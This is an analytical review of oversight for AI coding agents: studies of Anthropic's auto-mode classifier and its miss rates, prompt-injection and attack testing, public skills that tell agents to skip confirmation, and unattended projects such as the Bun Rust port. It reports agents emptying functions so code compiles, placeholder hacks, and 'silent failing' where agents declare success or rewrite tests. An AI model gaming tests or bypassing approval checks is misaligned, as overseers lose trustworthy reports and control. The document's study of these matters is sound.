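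The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. By the rule for when a check pays, with the same assumed costs and one bad action in a thousand, a reviewer who catches 5% of bad actions is worth the time only if a bad action would cost more than $6,000.

Approval fatigue surely explains some of this, but the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been less careful from the start, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor followed the same testers over time or randomly chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

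Fatigue within a session also can't account for most of the failure, because the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six while they were still fresh. They may have already had the habit of clicking through prompts, or not understood the commands. They may also not have cared, since they were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose and no colleagues to answer to. A developer who sees a command aimed at the company's live database would recognize the database's name and have a strong reason to stop. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic chose commands that were plainly dangerous. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences. It would be surprising if working on one's own project raised the catch rate from 14% to 89%, but it might well double it.

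The study also didn't test how often either reviewer blocks harmless actions, so a classifier that blocked everything would have had a catch rate of 100%. Auto mode evidently doesn't get its score that way. In the March account, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's employees. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published alongside the change, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block.

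### How much auto mode misses

Auto mode missed a larger share of real overreach than it did in the tester study. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions, and it let 17% through. The company called this "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

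The 52 cases were harder than the planted commands because the danger often depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the risk but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Users reviewing the actions themselves would at least know what they had meant. Anthropic assembled the set from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. People working on their own projects therefore do sometimes stop such actions, but the set can't be used to estimate how often employees missed them.

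Anthropic strengthened the classifier between March and August, partly with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Over the whole effort, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld one set of attacks so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier to it. On that set, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

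The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will obey them. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. That is a good result for the models, but it reveals little about auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models even in bypass mode, which has no classifier.

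Independent researchers published a stress test of auto mode in April 2026. Anthropic ran or paid for all the other measurements described here. That doesn't make them false, and the 17% figure is unflattering to the company. But Anthropic chose what to measure and when to report it, and it sells a product that people use more when it interrupts them less.

### Does it reduce harm in real work?

For evidence from ordinary use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. A 0 meant something the user could easily undo, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The model also graded how explicitly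 the user had asked for the action. It found harm of 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags and don't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode and serious harm occurs in 10 of each. If the system flags 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% although the modes are equally safe. The system could easily flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, if only because those sessions run longer and contain more actions. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful.

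The users also chose their mode, since auto mode was optional until August. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and then verifies each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which an error can reach 7 on Anthropic's scale, so they would look more dangerous even if the mode itself made no difference. Many users had also approved broad groups of commands in advance, so it is unclear how closely they supervised the manual sessions.

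Self-selection also makes the output figures hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it shipped about 25% more pull requests. But early adopters of a feature for long unattended runs are likely to have plenty of work to hand over, and they might have shipped more without it. More pull requests also mean more code for someone to review. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, which is more or less the expected result of removing interruptions.

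Still, customer accounts show why people want auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. one evening. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. His team uses such runs for tasks with a measurable score, such as reducing the errors that its evaluation software reports, so the agent can measure its own progress. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had begun building a similar tool that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

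The change of default makes a better comparison than these possible. On 14 August, many people moved to auto mode without choosing it, while Enterprise customers kept their existing default. Anthropic could compare harm per session in both groups before and after that date. A randomized trial, with some new accounts starting in each mode, would give even more reliable evidence.

### Who gains, and who should still look

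Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what the user did before. Bypass mode lets through practically all dangerous actions. The average tester let through 86%, while auto mode let through 11% in the same study and 17% in the older test on real overreach. The gain is hard to dispute for the quarter of sessions that began in bypass mode, and it is probably also large for anyone who clicks "Approve" by reflex.

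Users who did read every command may be worse off with auto mode. In March, Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers and presented auto mode mainly as a replacement for bypass mode. By August, the company was making auto mode the default for everyone on the affected plans who had not chosen otherwise, including careful reviewers who had never changed their settings because the old default suited them.

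Some of the gain may also disappear as people hand over more work, because a lower miss rate on each action doesn't guarantee fewer accidents in total. At the rates in the tester study, a person who ran eight times as many equally risky actions in auto mode would let through about as many bad ones as before. Few people will go that far. Zhou keeps three or four sessions open at once, and four sessions at an 11% miss rate would still let through only about half as many bad actions as one session supervised by the average tester.

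Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". People missed 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, but they faced one bad prompt hidden among dozens of dull ones. That task differs from an engineer's decision to spend twenty minutes reviewing six commands to a live database, and there is no measurement of how well people do the latter. Users seem to draw the line in similar places. Besides Kunsman's rule about infrastructure, Zhou checks whatever Claude writes about colleagues' pull requests before it is sent, and Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people.

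### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues accept that approval prompts tire people out, and cite Anthropic's March account of it. But they argue that if long use of agents makes people worse at overseeing them, removing people further from the work will leave them even less able to step in when it counts. This worry applies fairly well to auto mode, which brings the person back after repeated blocks, when something has gone wrong and they may not have looked at the session for an hour.

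They also describe how weak oversight could make itself weaker. Developers train and evaluate models partly on signs of user approval. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so a model trained on their approvals may learn to write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which users then read even less carefully. No one has shown this happening in Claude Code, but a 97% approval rate would still be a poor training signal.

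Mitchell and colleagues propose designing the review around the person. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, so that the reviewer sees related changes together. Before a consequential step, the software could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption their approval depends on. An organisation could assign the review to someone who gains nothing from approving quickly, though a developer working alone can't do this. It could also plant known errors, as the vendor did in Anthropic's study, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could turn it into a performance score.

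One objection the paper considers is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. It answers that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize while a long plan is still unfolding. That difference is real, but the paper is a position statement with no experiment, so it doesn't show that a redesigned review would catch 30% of dangerous commands, let alone 89%. It also notes early evidence that users dislike systems that make them think harder, and the spread of bypass mode is consistent with that.

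The two approaches overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated pre-checks. A classifier could approve routine actions and send doubtful ones to a rested person, with enough context to judge them. Zhou's abandoned prototype worked this way. Auto mode mostly sends blocked actions back to Claude instead, which keeps the run going but gives the person little practice at judging actions. Researchers could settle much of the argument by repeating the tester study with a third condition, in which people see only five requests per session and one is dangerous.

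### Skills that tell agents not to ask

Both approaches assume that the user, or the user's employer, decides when the agent must ask permission, but files that other people wrote can also affect this. One such file is a skill, a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches its description. A skill might explain how to publish a new version of a program, for example. People copy skills freely, so one line in a skill can reach many agents.

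In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public collections of code. They searched for phrases about oversight, labelled 2,097 of the passages by hand with a language model as second coder, and trained a detector to classify the rest. About 88,000 skills, or one in seventeen, contained an instruction that loosens human control. The most common instructions were to run a command with confirmation prompts turned off, to proceed without asking the user, and to continue where the agent would otherwise stop. Only 30% of these instructions had a condition, such as applying just in automated tests.

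Lines that tighten oversight, such as an instruction to wait for explicit approval before releasing anything, were more common than lines that loosen it, appearing in about 17% of skills. But among skills with similar amounts of language about oversight, those that run commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, and they did not have extra safeguards to compensate.

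Sanko and Tian regard most of these lines as conveniences, with no sign of intent to harm. But an author who wanted fewer interruptions on their own machine has also made that choice for strangers who use the skill, and nothing alerts them when an agent skips a check. A permission prompt that the harness enforces is more reliable than a request that the agent check in. Teams that rely only on such requests may find that a skill contradicts them.

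Security scanners don't reliably find these lines, because they look for malicious content. In a test set, the better of two open-source scanners, assisted by a language model, caught 46% of the lines that loosen oversight, and only 27% of its warnings were correct. Nearly a quarter of its warnings were for lines that tighten oversight. When Sanko and Tian asked the same language model about human control instead of malice, it caught 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

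The study measures what skills tell agents to do, and an agent may ignore those instructions. The detector makes mistakes, and the initial search missed many phrasings, so the true number of loosening lines is probably higher. These lines may be easier to correct than their number suggests, because most copies come from a few originals and people who adapt a skill rarely change what it tells the agent about oversight. Sanko and Tian estimate that editing the 100 families of near-identical skills with the most loosening would reach almost a quarter of all copies that contain loosening lines.

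## Bun, a C compiler and a browser: large programs written by unattended agents

Permission prompts and auto mode both check an agent's actions one at a time. On a large programming job, people can instead ignore the individual actions and keep testing the program the agents produce. Three projects from 2026 took this approach. The creator of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript, had agents translate it into another programming language. A researcher at Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had them write a web browser.

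| | Bun | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account published | July 2026 | February 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main model | Claude Fable 5, before its release | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| Agents at once | About 64 at peak | 16 | Hundreds |
| Length of the run | 11 days | Two weeks | About a week |
| New code | About 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Cost at public prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | Not given |
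| Result | In production use | Builds Linux, but can't yet replace a standard compiler | Did not compile when outsiders first tried it |

Bun turned out best, but it also had the newest model and the most attentive engineer, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### What Bun's agents had to work from

Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Failing to free memory leaks it, and freeing it twice or using it after freeing it can crash the program. Bun kept having such bugs. Rust frees most memory automatically, and in ordinary Rust code the compiler rejects the worst of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating the code to Rust, known as a port, would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, working on nothing else, and says the team would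 never have done it.

The agents could look up what the new code should do in 535,496 lines of existing Zig, and check their work with Bun's existing tests. Those tests are in TypeScript and run the finished program from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. If they had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden a mistake in the program. On one version of Linux, there are more than 60,000 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks.

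Sumner narrowed the job further by asking for Rust that looked like a mechanical, file-by-file conversion of the Zig, and by putting off improvements until after the release. This left the agents few design decisions, and a reviewer could compare each new file with the old one.

Few programming jobs come with this much detail. If the library wants its fines software rewritten in a new language, an agent that isn't sure whether to charge for the day of return can check the old program. An agent writing the software from scratch would have to ask somebody or guess. But if the old program overcharges every borrower by a day, a faithful port will too, so the detail helps only when it is correct.

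### Eleven days of translation

Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. A group of agents then worked out how long each part of every data structure in the program had to stay in memory, and recorded the results in a second document. Sumner read both documents himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

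The run consisted of about 50 workflows, each repeating one kind of job, such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or fixing failed tests. In most of them, one agent did the work, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

The reviewers were useful because they caught bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, the new code passed an object to a library that would close it a moment later. Rust freed the object as soon as that block of code ended, so the library would then have freed the same memory again. The objection that agents tend to approve their own patterns still has some force, because the writer and reviewers may share blind spots. Sumner gives examples of what the reviewers caught but doesn't say what share of the bugs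 they caught.

The process went wrong several times, and each time Sumner had Claude change the workflow instead of repairing the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a working copy began setting aside and discarding one another's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four separate copies. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or fill the disk, so he used the operating system to limit their memory and processing power, but the machine still crashed several times.

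According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors took about another 12 hours. (The article puts the number of errors at about 1,600, but Sumner's post gives 16,000.) None of the code had run until then. When the agents first ran the whole suite on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and on 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, tried several commands and merged the code.

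The run counts as unattended because nobody approved the agents' individual actions, but Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems and adjusting the workflows when he found them. He also read a good deal of the code side by side with the original. He can't have read all of it, because a million lines at one line a second would take about 280 hours, and 11 days have only 264. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and Sumner was responsible for much of that sophistication.

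The $165,000 would be a bargain if it replaced three engineers for a year, at $55,000 each. But it excludes Sumner's own time, the team's work after the merge, and the years Bun's developers had spent writing tests. A company without such a test suite would have to pay for one first or do without Sumner's main reason for trusting the code.

### The bugs that the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The reviewing agents and the full test suite had missed all 19, and the team had since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

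One line of the Zig program, for example, both added a file to a list and checked that the addition had worked. The agents translated it with a Rust command that looks equivalent, but Rust leaves that command out of the version that users get, so the file was never added. This broke live reloading for some web projects, although it worked in the version that developers use for debugging.

Another regression came from a placeholder value. The Zig code stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048, but an agent set the block size to 64 and left a comment saying this was a stand-in until a later phase. That cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

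Tests are usually kept small so that they run quickly, which makes them bad at finding limits that only very large projects reach. They also check only what somebody thought to check, so a port may pass every test and still lose behaviour that users rely on but no developer wrote down.

Sumner's team kept checking the code after the merge. Anthropic's security tool reviewed it 11 times. The team also set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun's parsers huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to around 15 pull requests. Agents write those fixes, and people review them.

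The port also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version's memory use climbed to 6.7 gigabytes, while the new version's levelled off at about 0.6. The new version was also 2–5% faster in his benchmarks.

These claims come from an interested party. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner was using his employer's unreleased model. But outsiders can run the software. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone had noticed, and Willison found it in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which sells database tools and hosting, had found that its pool of database connections stopped working on the old version after a server paused and resumed. An engineer there told Sumner that the Rust version handled this, and a memory leak, "perfectly".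 Prisma launched a public test of its hosting service using the Rust version.

*Bun 1.4* (2026) brought the Rust version to the wider public on 20 August. Two weeks later, in the release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), Sumner labelled about 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. Some were serious for the people they affected. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, a command for deleting folders failed, and Bun on Macs could not find some addresses on company networks. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released a day later, fixed at least one bug that 1.4.1 had introduced.

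The port probably didn't cause all of these regressions. Bun 1.4 also added many features, and the release notes don't trace each regression to its cause. One regression affected how JavaScript joins the items in a list, which is probably handled by Bun's JavaScript engine, a C++ library that was not ported. Judging the port also requires a comparison with earlier releases, which is missing. If a typical release written in Zig also broke 15 things, the port would look remarkably safe, but if it broke two or three, the speed of the change caused real problems for users.

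### A compiler whose agents could check their work against GCC

A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. C suits an experiment with agents because it is a standard language that already has large public test suites and several good compilers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking agents to write a new C compiler in Rust that could compile Linux. He specified parts of the design but left the details to the agents, which had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

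The set-up was much simpler than Sumner's. Each of the 16 agents ran in bypass mode inside its own container, a sealed-off computing environment. A loop like the Ralph Wiggum method started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent created a small text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control system made the second choose again. No agent was in charge. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop when it killed every process of the same type.

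Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build real open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests for those. He reasoned that if the tests were even slightly wrong, Claude would work hard on the wrong problem. Near the end, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he built an automatic check that blocked such changes.

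He also had to design the feedback around Claude's limitations. Each new session began with no memory of the earlier ones, so he told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress. Long test reports would have filled up Claude's limited context, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Because Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.

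Each agent always got the same sample of tests, so it could notice when its latest change broke one, but different agents got different samples. A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including any particular test, but with 16 independent samples, the chance that at least one agent has that test is about 81%. With 1% samples, it is about 15%.

Sixteen agents are useful only if they have separate tasks to work on. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that he trusted to compile the files correctly. His test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files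 were fine. If it didn't, the agent could compile some of them with GCC instead and try again.

If exactly one of 100 files is bad, an agent can find it in at most seven builds by switching half of the remaining candidates back to GCC each time. The agents started with different selections of files, so they found different bugs and could work at the same time. Some files failed only in combination with another, and Carlini needed a further technique to find those pairs.

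After nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler could build a version of Linux that starts up on three kinds of processor. It could also build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most of the test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

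The compiler still couldn't replace GCC. It couldn't compile some projects, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps in making a program, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on the most common kind of desktop processor. The compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler leaves that part to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

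Carlini's earlier result with Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, shows why passing tests isn't enough. That model also produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The tests checked language features mostly separately, while a real program uses thousands of them together. Carlini wrote that when tests pass it is easy to assume the job is done, "when this is rarely the case". He used to work breaking into companies' software to find its weaknesses, and is uneasy about programmers releasing code they have never checked themselves.

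### A browser that didn't build

Willison called the compiler "Anthropic's version of Cursor's FastRender project". FastRender is the browser, which Cursor had published about three weeks earlier as a test of how many agents could work on one program.

At first, Cursor gave all the agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held locks for too long, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planner agents studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Worker agents each took a task, finished it and submitted the result without consulting one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

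Cursor said its agents had built a browser from scratch, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works". Programmers who downloaded the code found that it didn't compile. Cursor's own automatic builds had been failing too, and one critic who checked the last hundred changes found no version that built cleanly. Others objected to "from scratch", since the browser used existing libraries, including parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine.

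Cursor repaired the build within days and added instructions, after which outsiders could run the browser. It displayed recognisable pages with obvious glitches. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the experiment, defended the broken builds as a deliberate trade-off. He argued that if every change had to compile, hundreds of agents would keep waiting for each other, so he accepted a small, steady number of errors that other agents would fix later.

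That is a sensible way to run the middle of a project. Bun's agents wrote hundreds of thousands of lines before any of them compiled. But Sumner did not merge the code until every test passed, while Cursor announced its browser without a version that a stranger could build. Cursor's target was fairly clear, because public standards describe in great detail how browsers should behave. But a standard only stops bad changes if somebody turns it into a check that the agents have to pass. Compiling is about the easiest check, and one clean build before the announcement would have spared Cursor most of the criticism.

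People at Cursor designed the system of planners and workers before the run, and the agents wrote the browser's code during it. The working version that outsiders eventually saw included repairs made afterwards, so it is poor evidence of what the agents had achieved by the end of the week.

### Do long runs fail without anyone noticing?

Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that many people who report successful long runs have broken software and don't know it. He calls this "silent failing". An agent fails at a task, declares success and carries on, and the error spreads to whatever it builds next. It may also delete a failing test or write the expected answer directly into the code. Gorman gives the browser and the compiler as examples and says neither worked. He wrote three months after Sumner's account but doesn't discuss Bun.

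The browser fits his description well, at least as Cursor first published it. The agents kept adding code to a program that wouldn't build, and outsiders had to point this out. But anyone who had tried to build the program, or looked at the results of Cursor's automatic builds, would have seen the failure.

Gorman's claim that the compiler "didn't work" is too harsh. It can build a working copy of Linux, which is a fairly demanding test, even if it needs help from GCC, and Carlini listed its faults himself. Gorman has a stronger case if he means that it didn't work reliably. Agents broke old features without noticing, and they stopped only when Carlini gave them a check that caught these errors.

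Bun is the hardest case for Gorman's argument, because people use the result every day. But its agents also began to fail in the way he describes, by emptying out functions to make the code compile, until Sumner noticed and stopped them. The tests would probably have exposed most of the empty functions later, but not any that they didn't cover. No test covered the filename placeholder. An agent left it in the code with a note saying it was a placeholder, the reviewing agents let it through, and every test passed. The fault was discovered only when real projects ran into it.

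Bun is evidence that agents can produce a large, useful program over several days without a person approving each step. One engineer, Sumner, was enough to watch the process and keep correcting it, given a very good test suite and an old program to copy. Because he intervened throughout, Bun doesn't refute Gorman's narrower claim, which is about agents that work reliably with no human intervention at all.

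Gorman's claim is also hard to disprove as it stands. He suspects that many reported successes had hidden human help, in which case they don't count as autonomous, and he expects the code to be broken if there was no help. He says that mutation testing usually confirms this. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to a program's code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and counts how many of them the tests detect. It is a good way to measure how well a test suite catches errors, but an undetected change shows a gap in the tests, not necessarily a fault in the program. He gives no mutation results for the browser or the compiler.

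Sumner could have got stronger evidence by withholding a tenth of Bun's roughly 4,000 test files from the agents and running them only once the rest passed. If nearly all of the withheld tests had passed, the agents would have had to reproduce behaviour that the visible tests didn't check. If many had failed, that would have been good evidence that the agents had written code to satisfy the tests they could see.

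## StrongDM and HumanLayer: software that no person reads

Jarred Sumner read a good deal of the new Bun's million lines, though he could not have read them all. At StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, a small team has worked since July 2025 under a rule that nobody reads the code. HumanLayer, a start-up that makes tools for programmers, stopped reading its code in the same month and had thrown the program away by the end of the year.

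Programmers call this way of working a dark or lights-off factory, after car plants that need no lighting because only robots work there. StrongDM says it works and HumanLayer says it doesn't, but neither has published enough evidence to show which is right. The SlopCodeBench benchmark provides more systematic evidence, though on much smaller programs.

### How StrongDM replaces the reader

The team began with Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan and Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". He traces the idea to a version of Claude from October 2024. In his experience, earlier models' mistakes piled up over a long run until the program collapsed, but this version began to build correct work on correct work.

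Without reviewers, the team needed something else to catch mistakes, and ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents took shortcuts, such as a function that always returns "true", which can pass a narrow test without doing anything useful. An agent that can reach a test can also rewrite it, like the agent in the library example that changes the expected fine. The team ended up with roughly this process:

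1. People write a specification of what the software should do and which constraints matter.
2. They also set out scenarios, each of which is the story of a user getting something done from start to finish. One might follow a new employee who needs the finance team's files and should lose access to them on changing jobs.
3. Agents write the program. The team often stores the scenarios outside the code base, where the coding agents can't see them.
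4. The program runs through the scenarios, using simulated copies of the outside services it depends on, such as Slack and Google Drive.
5. A language model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.
6. The agents revise the program and repeat the cycle until the results are good enough.

Hiding the scenarios from the agents makes it harder for them to cheat. Bun's agents could see every test they had to pass, so a perfect score was weaker evidence than it looked. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is expensive but catches many problems.

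The protection probably weakens with use, though. If the agents learn after every round which scenarios failed, they can gradually fit the program to those scenarios without reading them. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with test data, so they keep some back for a single final check. McCarthy's account doesn't mention keeping back any scenarios this way.

The team replaced the usual pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction, the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the program goes through 200 scenarios five times each and the judge approves 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. A percentage makes sense for software that contains a language model, because the same request can produce a different result each time. It is less suitable for access control, because a program that let the wrong person into the payroll in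 three of 1,000 runs could still score 99.7%. The score also depends on the judge's accuracy. If 60 of the 1,000 runs were bad and the judge missed half of them, the score would be 97% instead of 94%.

### Copies of Slack, Okta and Google Drive

StrongDM's product manages permissions across services that other companies run. Testing it thousands of times an hour on the real services would run into usage limits and fees, and might look like an attack. The team therefore had agents build working imitations of six of them: Okta (employee logins), Jira (project tracking), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy calls the collection the Digital Twin Universe. The team can also use it to simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

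As Willison understood it, the agents received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that responded to requests in the same way, with a simple interface on top. To keep the copies accurate, Taylor required them to work with the popular software libraries that developers use to connect to the real service. Like GCC in Carlini's compiler project, these libraries are software that the agents didn't write and can check their work against. In one demonstration, a stream of simulated employees introduced themselves in a simulated Slack before asking for access to other simulated systems.

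McCarthy says that developers could always have built such copies, but nobody would have paid for them. That seems right, and building them may be the most useful idea here, even for teams that do read their code. But a copy of Okta, for example, won't reproduce any behavior that Okta's documentation and libraries don't show, so the program may pass every scenario and then fail for a customer.

### What StrongDM spends and what it has shown

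McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a team could improve its factory if it hasn't spent at least $1,000 per engineer that day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison puts that at about $20,000 per engineer per month, or $720,000 a year for a team of three. He says the method is far less interesting at that price, and he manages with a $200 monthly subscription himself.

At the $54 an hour assumed earlier for a reviewer, $1,000 would buy more than 18 hours of human review every day. This comparison is biased toward human review, because the $1,000 spent on tokens also covers writing and testing the code. Even so, a dark factory saves money only if it produces far more code than two full-time reviewers could read.

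Neither McCarthy nor StrongDM's blog post on the factory gives a satisfaction score, a defect rate or a count of failures that customers encountered. Outsiders can look at two pieces of software. One is a store for agents' conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of code. The other is Attractor, the coding agent that runs the factory. StrongDM published Attractor as three documents and no code, so anyone who wants it has to have an agent write the program from the documents.

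The best outside evidence is Willison's visit in October 2025. Three months after starting, the team showed him a working agent, copies of half a dozen services and many simulated testers. He was an invited guest at a demonstration, but this was still a lot for three people to have built, and they did it before the more reliable models of November 2025. A demonstration can't show how easily agents will be able to change the software after two years of additions.

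Security software is a harder test of this approach than most software. Willison calls it the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that regulation isn't ready for how this approach affects responsibility. Scenarios describe what users want to do, so they can miss a vulnerability that an attacker would look for and a person reading the code might notice. An automated attack or an outside audit might also find it, so StrongDM could answer much of this criticism by publishing the results of one.

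The team still supports the idea. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* appeared in May 2026 because people kept asking how to copy it. It advises them to check the work independently of what the agent claims, and to let events start runs automatically only once the basic loop works.

### HumanLayer tries it and gives up

HumanLayer's founder, Dex Horthy, has become the best-known critic of dark factories, and he has a commercial interest in the subject. His company's first product let agents ask people for approval through Slack or email, and its current one helps teams plan and steer the work of coding agents. His story about what happens when people stop reading code is good for that business, though it is also embarrassing because it is about his own software.

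Horthy (2026), in *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, says that HumanLayer "went full lights off" in July 2025. Other accounts suggest slightly more human involvement. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, a profile that also advertises one of his talks, describes a lightly supervised factory. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says that at one stage he advised reading the agents' plans and skipping the code. Either way, agents wrote the program and people stopped reading it. The team also deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover.

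They didn't. After three or four months the program had 30,000 to 40,000 lines. The agents had spread its core, a state machine that tracks what stage each job has reached, over four processes that exchanged messages in three different ways. Horthy says such code is very hard to change in one place without breaking it in another. Sooner or later, he says, a fault appears that no agent can fix, however good the prompt, and somebody has to work through months of unfamiliar code while the site is down and users are angry. In November and December, HumanLayer discarded the program and rebuilt it because that was easier than repairing it.

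A person could have read the code. At one line a second, 35,000 lines take about ten hours. At a tenth of that speed, they take about 100 hours, or an hour and a half per working day over three or four months. The real figure would be higher because agents rewrite the same lines many times, but reading still looks like little work compared with starting again.

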